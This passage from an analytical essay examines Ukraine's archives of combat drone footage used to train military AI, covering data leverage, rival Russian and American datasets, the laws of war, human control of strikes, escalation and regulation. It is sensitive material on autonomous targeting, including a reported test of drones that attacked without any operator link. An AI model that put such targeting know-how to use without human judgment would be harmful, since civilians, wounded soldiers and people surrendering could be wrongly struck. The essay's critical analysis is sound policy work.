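They also concede that battlefield data loses value as warfare changes, that synthetic (computer-generated) data is improving quickly, and that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own. Partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine restricts access too tightly. They reply that American and Israeli data comes largely from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents, so it can't replace a record of two large armies fighting with drones. The United States also wastes much of the data it could collect. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the navy keeps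 only a tiny part.

Most of this is convincing as long as the war continues, because partners need new data as their models age. After a ceasefire, the supply of new combat footage would shrink or stop, and the footage already on the platform would keep ageing. A partner that kept its old model would then lose much less, since Ukraine would have less new data to offer. Ukraine's leverage may therefore be weakest when it is negotiating over its security after the war.

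The paper also overstates what is on offer by describing it as millions of hours of footage, since the ministry's labelled frames amount to about 46 hours. This does little harm to the argument, because a partner can't get new labelled examples from an old copy. But the advantage is easier to match, since a competitor would need far less than millions of hours to build something comparable.

Britain was the first partner to sign up, although support from the United States matters most to their argument. American companies had another way to get footage of the war.

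### Footage outside the ministry's control

In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence offered its half a million hours of labelled footage to approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, would not tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from. He suggested civilian uses such as parcel delivery as well as military ones. The company already had a seven-year contract, worth up to $708 million, to label data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government.

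This weakens the leverage argument, because a customer who can get labelled footage from a company in Virginia has less reason to accept the ministry's conditions. How much less depends on facts Kant did not give, such as how recent the footage is and whether more will follow. The footage could have come from combat units, volunteers, the Ukrainian state or clips posted online. It could also have come from OCHI, though no evidence suggests it did.

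RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) attributes the offer to Ukraine in its headline, but the article is about Enabled Intelligence's library. If the headline were right, the Ukrainian state would have been letting a foreign company distribute footage while telling its own partners that they could not take any away. A government could make different deals for different material, but neither the article's opening nor Kant's interview supports that explanation.

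Russia has a similar service for its own developers. In October 2026 its defence ministry announced a database of video from FPV drones, multicopters and fixed-wing drones for training onboard AI. A deputy minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said more than 40 organisations were connected to it, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. The ministry also said it had written a common classification standard, which would address the problem of inconsistent labels that the Avengers team also faced. Developers upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and correctly formatted.

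These claims all come from the Russian ministry, and being connected to a database falls far short of having a model that works in combat. Still, they suggest that Russia is catching up. In March, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War had told Euromaidan Press that Russia did not yet have a unified system for such data. Russia had relied heavily on Western servers, which made it hard to store footage from every drone. Ukraine's allies would find Russian footage a poor substitute for Ukrainian footage in any case, because it mostly shows the equipment of Ukraine and its suppliers, though China might find that more interesting.

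### What became of OCHI

OCHI has no visible part in any of these deals. In December 2024 Dmitriev said he was talking to representatives of foreign allies, but there appears to be no public report of how those talks ended. English-language coverage of OCHI since then largely repeats the Reuters interview. The last independent sign of OCHI's use is Kateryna Aniskina's May 2025 survey of military software, which came three months before Shmyhal's order on DELTA.

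If that order really made crews share all their data through DELTA, OCHI would have had to connect to DELTA or lose its live video. OCHI may also have carried on as before, since such orders take time to reach every unit. Either way, it would still be unclear what happened to the video OCHI had already stored. Resolution No. 310 covers software products created within the ministry or by military units and institutions under it, so it would not automatically cover a private non-profit's archive.

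Meanwhile, writers began attributing OCHI's figures to other collections. In December 2024, DroneXL (2024) wrote that Ukraine had accumulated two million hours of footage, but still named OCHI as the system that gathered it. By March 2026, OCHI was no longer named as the source of the figure. In *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, Macaulay (2026) attributed the two million hours, or 228 years, to analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate of what Ukraine as a whole had collected by late 2024. Hunder had asked Bendett, among other outside experts, to comment on Dmitriev's archive, so the number very probably came from Dmitriev.

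In June 2026 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle attributed the figure to the ministry. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reported that Ukraine had opened a portal with "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, or 228 years, growing by more than five terabytes a day. The article does not mention OCHI, but all three numbers match what Reuters had reported about OCHI eighteen months earlier.

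The numbers are too old to describe a merged archive. If OCHI kept adding footage at its average rate up to December 2024, it would have gained another 1 million to 1.5 million hours by June 2026 and held more than three million in total, without the ministry's video. "Direct access" is also wrong, because the resolution expressly forbids it.

No known source shows that the two archives were joined. The ministry says that most of the Avengers Labs data comes from DELTA and has not said where the rest comes from, so a few of the five million frames could have come from OCHI. But Britain's agreement covers the ministry's platform, and there is no evidence that the British companies chosen to use it will be able to train on Dmitriev's two million hours of footage.

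## Ethical, legal and escalation objections, and the replies

Max Hunder's Reuters report on OCHI quotes two outside experts on the archive's value but no critics, and nobody appears to have objected to OCHI by name since then. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* names OCHI, but its ethical argument is about autonomous weapons in general. The objections relevant to OCHI come from people writing about the defence ministry's data, combat data from any source, or the weapons such data helps to build.

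### The people in the footage

In March 2026, the ministry announced that companies could train models on its videos. *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (Kramer, 2026), published in the New York Times, describes drivers swerving and soldiers jumping aside, shooting at the drone or throwing things at it just before it strikes. This footage is useful for training because guidance software has to react to such movements, but it also records the deaths of some of the people shown.

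Kramer wrote that using such videos had raised ethical concerns, but he did not name anyone who held them. commonspace.eu's *Ukraine to develop AI training models using battlefield drone data* repeated the point, citing the Times, and mentioned the risk of leaking sensitive data. Kramer and UNITED24 Media both cited the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war. But the ICRC objects to weapons that choose targets without human oversight, and its objection would apply equally to a weapon trained without footage of people.

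In *Battlefield Data for AI*, Manuel Herranz, who runs a company that sells AI training data, makes a much fuller case about combat data in general. He accepts that Ukraine is defending itself and that asking for consent is often impossible, since a civilian can't negotiate with a drone overhead and a target will refuse. Filming may still be lawful. But he argues that a military need to film someone does not give companies permanent permission to use the video later in delivery drones or police cameras. That distinction holds even though Herranz has a commercial interest in strict standards, since his company advertises its data as ethical.

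The Geneva Conventions have a rule on exposing people, but it covers less than the objection does. Article 13 of the Third Convention requires a state to protect prisoners of war "against insults and public curiosity", as quoted in Prison Insider's *Prisoners of war must be protected from public curiosity under Geneva Convention*. The UK government's *Public curiosity in the 1949 Geneva Conventions* says the drafters in 1949 were probably thinking of prisoners paraded through the streets. Article 27 of the Fourth Convention gives the same protection to civilians in the hands of the opposing side or an occupying power.

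Most people in drone footage are neither prisoners nor civilians in enemy hands. A Russian soldier under attack is not yet a prisoner, and a Ukrainian villager filmed by a Ukrainian drone is not in enemy hands. Surrender is the important exception, because a video of it may show a combatant becoming a prisoner. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. Images of the dead are also sensitive. Writing as an ICRC legal adviser, Mahnad (2022) sets out in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* the ICRC's call for media outlets to show restraint, so that both captured and killed combatants receive the protection the law gives them.

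Whether closed training use breaks the rule depends on who counts as "the public". The ICRC's 2020 commentary on the Third Convention defines the public as anyone not directly involved in handling the prisoners, including other people on the detaining side, as Euromaidan Press' *No, Ukraine's videos of Russian POWs do not contravene the Geneva Convention* (2022) explains. On that reading, a volunteer who labels a frame showing a recognisable prisoner is a member of the public, even if the frame never leaves a ministry server. Labelling could therefore break the rule, but training probably does not, because software processes the frame and the outside developers never receive it. The commentary is influential but not binding, and no court appears to have applied it to training data.

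The footage may also be evidence. Human Rights Watch has documented drone attacks that killed and injured civilians in Kherson, and video of such an attack could help identify who was responsible. Herranz points out that preparing video for training can destroy its value as evidence, because developers crop and compress it and often remove the time and place. He recommends keeping an untouched original and a separate copy for training. This applies to OCHI, whose team first stored its video as a record of the war, but there is no public information on whether it keeps untouched originals.

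An archive could avoid much of the legal problem with prisoners by leaving surrender footage out of the training set, but a model trained on that set would not learn to recognize surrender.

### Who counts as a target

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian. It also forbids attacking anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or is helpless because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape.

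A single video frame is a poor basis for deciding whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A badly wounded soldier wears the same uniform as an unhurt one, and a soldier lying still may be unconscious or hiding. If the only label is "infantry", a model learns to mark them all the same way. The ministry's labelled frames include infantry, but the ministry does not appear to have said whether the labels distinguish wounded or surrendering soldiers.

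Herranz argues that labels such as "hostile" and "target" are judgements that people make under uncertainty and often in a hurry. He wants each label to come with a record of who made it, how confident they were and how it was checked. An interviewee told GZERO Media that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian during this war, but that people noticed the error, so nobody died.

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Storing footage does not trigger this review, because a video archive is not a weapon. But a recognition model that helps a drone find or follow its target is part of how the weapon works, so reviewers would need to know how the model behaves.

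In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how it fails. An attacker who cannot anticipate a system's effects cannot limit them as the law requires. Ukrainian developers also prefer small models that they can retrain quickly, which makes legal review harder. A full review after every update would slow them down a great deal, but a review of an earlier version may reveal little about the one in use. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) records that the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 to discuss reviews of weapons that many separate groups develop and modify.

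Britain is also bound by Article 36 and would have to review weapons that use models trained in Kyiv. Its reviewers could test such a model on their own footage. To find out why it fails, they might also need to see the images it was trained on, which the companies are not allowed to take away. The two governments may have agreed on some form of inspection, but they have not announced one.

Moving a model to another place can make it much more dangerous even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it marks 90 per cent of soldiers and 4 per cent of civilians as soldiers. Near the front, among 950 soldiers and 50 civilians, it would mark 855 soldiers and two civilians. In a town with 50 soldiers and 950 civilians, it would mark 45 soldiers and 38 civilians, so almost half of the people it marked would be civilians.

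These numbers are invented, and the real error rates would probably change too. According to Human Rights Watch, the people who stayed in Kherson were mostly older or could not easily leave. Training footage from such places may include few children or crowds. Equipment poses a similar problem, since a Soviet-designed tank that belongs to the enemy near Kharkiv might belong to an ally elsewhere.

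Human Rights Watch makes the related point in its June briefing that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. The briefing cites a news report on Ukraine's offer of data to its allies but does not mention OCHI.

Supporters of Ukraine's programme reply that real footage should reduce such mistakes. Simulations rarely capture everything UNITED24 Media lists, including drones under jamming, explosions on thermal cameras and vehicles their crews are trying to hide. Scraped video is a poor alternative, because people tend to post clips of dramatic hits and leave out hours of empty roads. Developers still use it, and *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), a commentary published by CNA, is about a Russian team that trained a drone on scraped footage of the war in Ukraine.

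The reply is convincing for tanks but much less so for people. Real images of tanks under netting will help a model find others, but more images of people on foot will not settle whom a soldier may lawfully attack. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argue in Asia Times that data from armed conflict is almost always insufficient for changing human situations. They add that technical accuracy does not make an attack lawful, because the attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ministry could strengthen its case by publishing how often its models mark civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering as targets.

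### Who decides to strike

Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone. Kramer reports that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jammers block the signal or the target is out of radio range. Models trained on labelled combat footage make it easier for a drone to finish an attack without a radio link to its operator.

Ukrainian officials say that people still decide whether to attack. Yurii Myronenko of the defence ministry told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, "but the decision ultimately lies with the operator". In March 2026 the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the future of warfare belonged to autonomous systems and that Ukraine aimed to increase autonomy in drones and other combat platforms.

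CSIS describes Ukraine's long-term aim as the greatest possible autonomy, with human input limited to decisions to attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. It also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The aim and the rules are compatible in principle, but Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS published its report in 2025. The rules may be internal, and without a definition it is hard to know which drones they forbid.

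It is also difficult to verify a target in the final stages if jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target beforehand but may not be able to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time a soldier could raise his hands or a civilian car could pull up beside the target.

Supporters quoted by Kramer compare an autonomous drone with artillery fired at soldiers miles away. The comparison works fairly well for terminal guidance, where the drone follows a vehicle its operator has chosen. Such a drone may be more accurate than a shell, which can't be called back either. The comparison works much less well for a drone that searches an area, because the operator chooses only the area and the software does the gunner's job of choosing the target.

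Gizmodo reports that Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril, compares autonomous weapons with landmines. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so even a mediocre recognition model could be an improvement. But most countries have banned anti-personnel mines for that very reason, so being better than a mine is a very low standard.

At least one Ukrainian test appears to have gone beyond what the ministry's current rules allow. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no video link and instructions to attack whatever they found. Crews who flew over afterwards found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only public evidence of this test. If it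 is accurate, no operator could have seen that a soldier was wounded and stopped the attack.

Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee that the person exercises judgment. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the "human-in-the-loop" argument was nonsensical because operators are under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. Human Rights Watch gives an example from Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had proposed as a target. Ukraine's command posts may allow more time, but there are no published figures on how long their officers take or how often they reject an alarm.

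The interviewee who told GZERO Media about the misidentified soldier called human control a safety measure as well as an ethical one. Ukrainian units therefore have a practical reason to keep it while the software makes obvious mistakes. Better training data should make those mistakes rarer and so weaken that reason, but the ethical reason would remain. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that people must keep real control whenever a weapon selects and attacks a person.

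### Escalation and spread

Schwarz and Dorsey warn that autonomous weapons could turn a crisis into a war, or make an existing war more violent, because of a faulty sensor or a false sign of attack. Leaders might also overestimate such weapons and strike first. In Ukraine, where two armies already attack each other every day, one mistaken drone strike is unlikely to change the course of the war. The danger is greater on a tense border between countries at peace, where a model trained on Ukrainian footage might later be used.

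An arms race is a more immediate concern. Fedorov justified the release of data by saying that Ukraine "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". Seven months later Russia announced its own data service, as Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reported. The timing suggests that Russia was responding but does not prove it, since the Russian army had its own reasons to want better drones. President Zelensky had warned in 2025 of a dangerous escalation linked to drones and AI, according to a summary of press coverage by the news aggregator Ground News.

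Ukraine's main reply is that it is fighting for survival against a larger army. CSIS calls replacing soldiers with machines an "existential necessity" for a force that Russia greatly outnumbers. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

Restraint by Ukraine probably would not stop Russia either. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to New York Times reporting that Schwarz and Dorsey cite, its operators had programmed it to fly there, and an AI system then chose the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks. The strike came three months before Russia announced its data service.

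The evidence is weaker for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence says finds and selects targets itself. The OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry, repeats the claim, but according to its summary of one listed article, current drones do not use AI for control.

Schwarz and Dorsey answer that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own duties under the laws of war. They are right, but those laws do not forbid training a recognition model, so Ukraine can accept the principle and continue its programme. It is difficult to follow the law in practice when weapons change faster than regulators can write rules and the enemy, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*, operates without restrictions. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* argues that these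 concerns are a reason to build rules while the technology is entering use, rather than to withhold the data.

Self-defence is a good argument for using the footage against Russia now, but a weaker one for what foreign companies might do with their models after the war. A model that finds a particular vehicle will gradually lose its value as armies change their equipment, but one that finds people may stay useful much longer because human bodies and movements hardly change. Herranz points out that the same thermal detector could help find a missing child or track migrants.

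Some of this spread is already planned. British officials have named airports, prisons and railways as possible later sites for the fibre-optic sensors that British companies developed with access to Ukrainian data, according to Herranz. This would apply what developers learned from war data in places with different people and laws, although it would not involve moving a drone's target detector into a prison. In July 2026 the Order of Malta, a Catholic humanitarian order, warned that Ukraine, where the data originates, should not become a testing ground for AI, as Makarevych (2026) reported from Kyiv in *Order of Malta Calls for Human-Centered AI to Support Ukraine's Recovery*.

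### The Geneva decision and rules on data

States meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to hold further talks to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

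The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding treaty put civilians at risk. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so Russia can block any text. Two years is also a long time in this field, where the Avengers Labs platform went from a government resolution to its first foreign partner in about six months.

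The Geneva talks are about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Some proposals would ban systems that target people directly or behave too unpredictably for a person to control, and regulate the rest. Such rules could stop a company from using footage to build a banned weapon, but they would not necessarily restrict the footage or software that marks targets for an officer who decides whether to attack.

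Human Rights Watch makes the most direct proposal on data in its June briefing for a separate UN discussion on military AI. It calls on states to ensure that systems contributing to the use of force do not rely on data that is unreliable, inappropriate or gathered in breach of international law, including human rights law. It also calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until that and other safeguards are in place. Ukraine is unlikely to accept the moratorium while Russia keeps using such systems. The data rule would be easier to follow, because Ukraine could keep its footage if it recorded where each video came from and removed what was unlawful or unreliable.

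The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules on training data, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A model loses the exemption if someone also uses it for policing or other civilian work. For high-risk uses, its developers must then account for the data's origin and labelling, and the original purpose of collecting any personal data, as Herranz explains. Britain, the first foreign partner on the ministry's platform, is outside the EU, so these rules would not cover a system that a British company built and used only in Britain.
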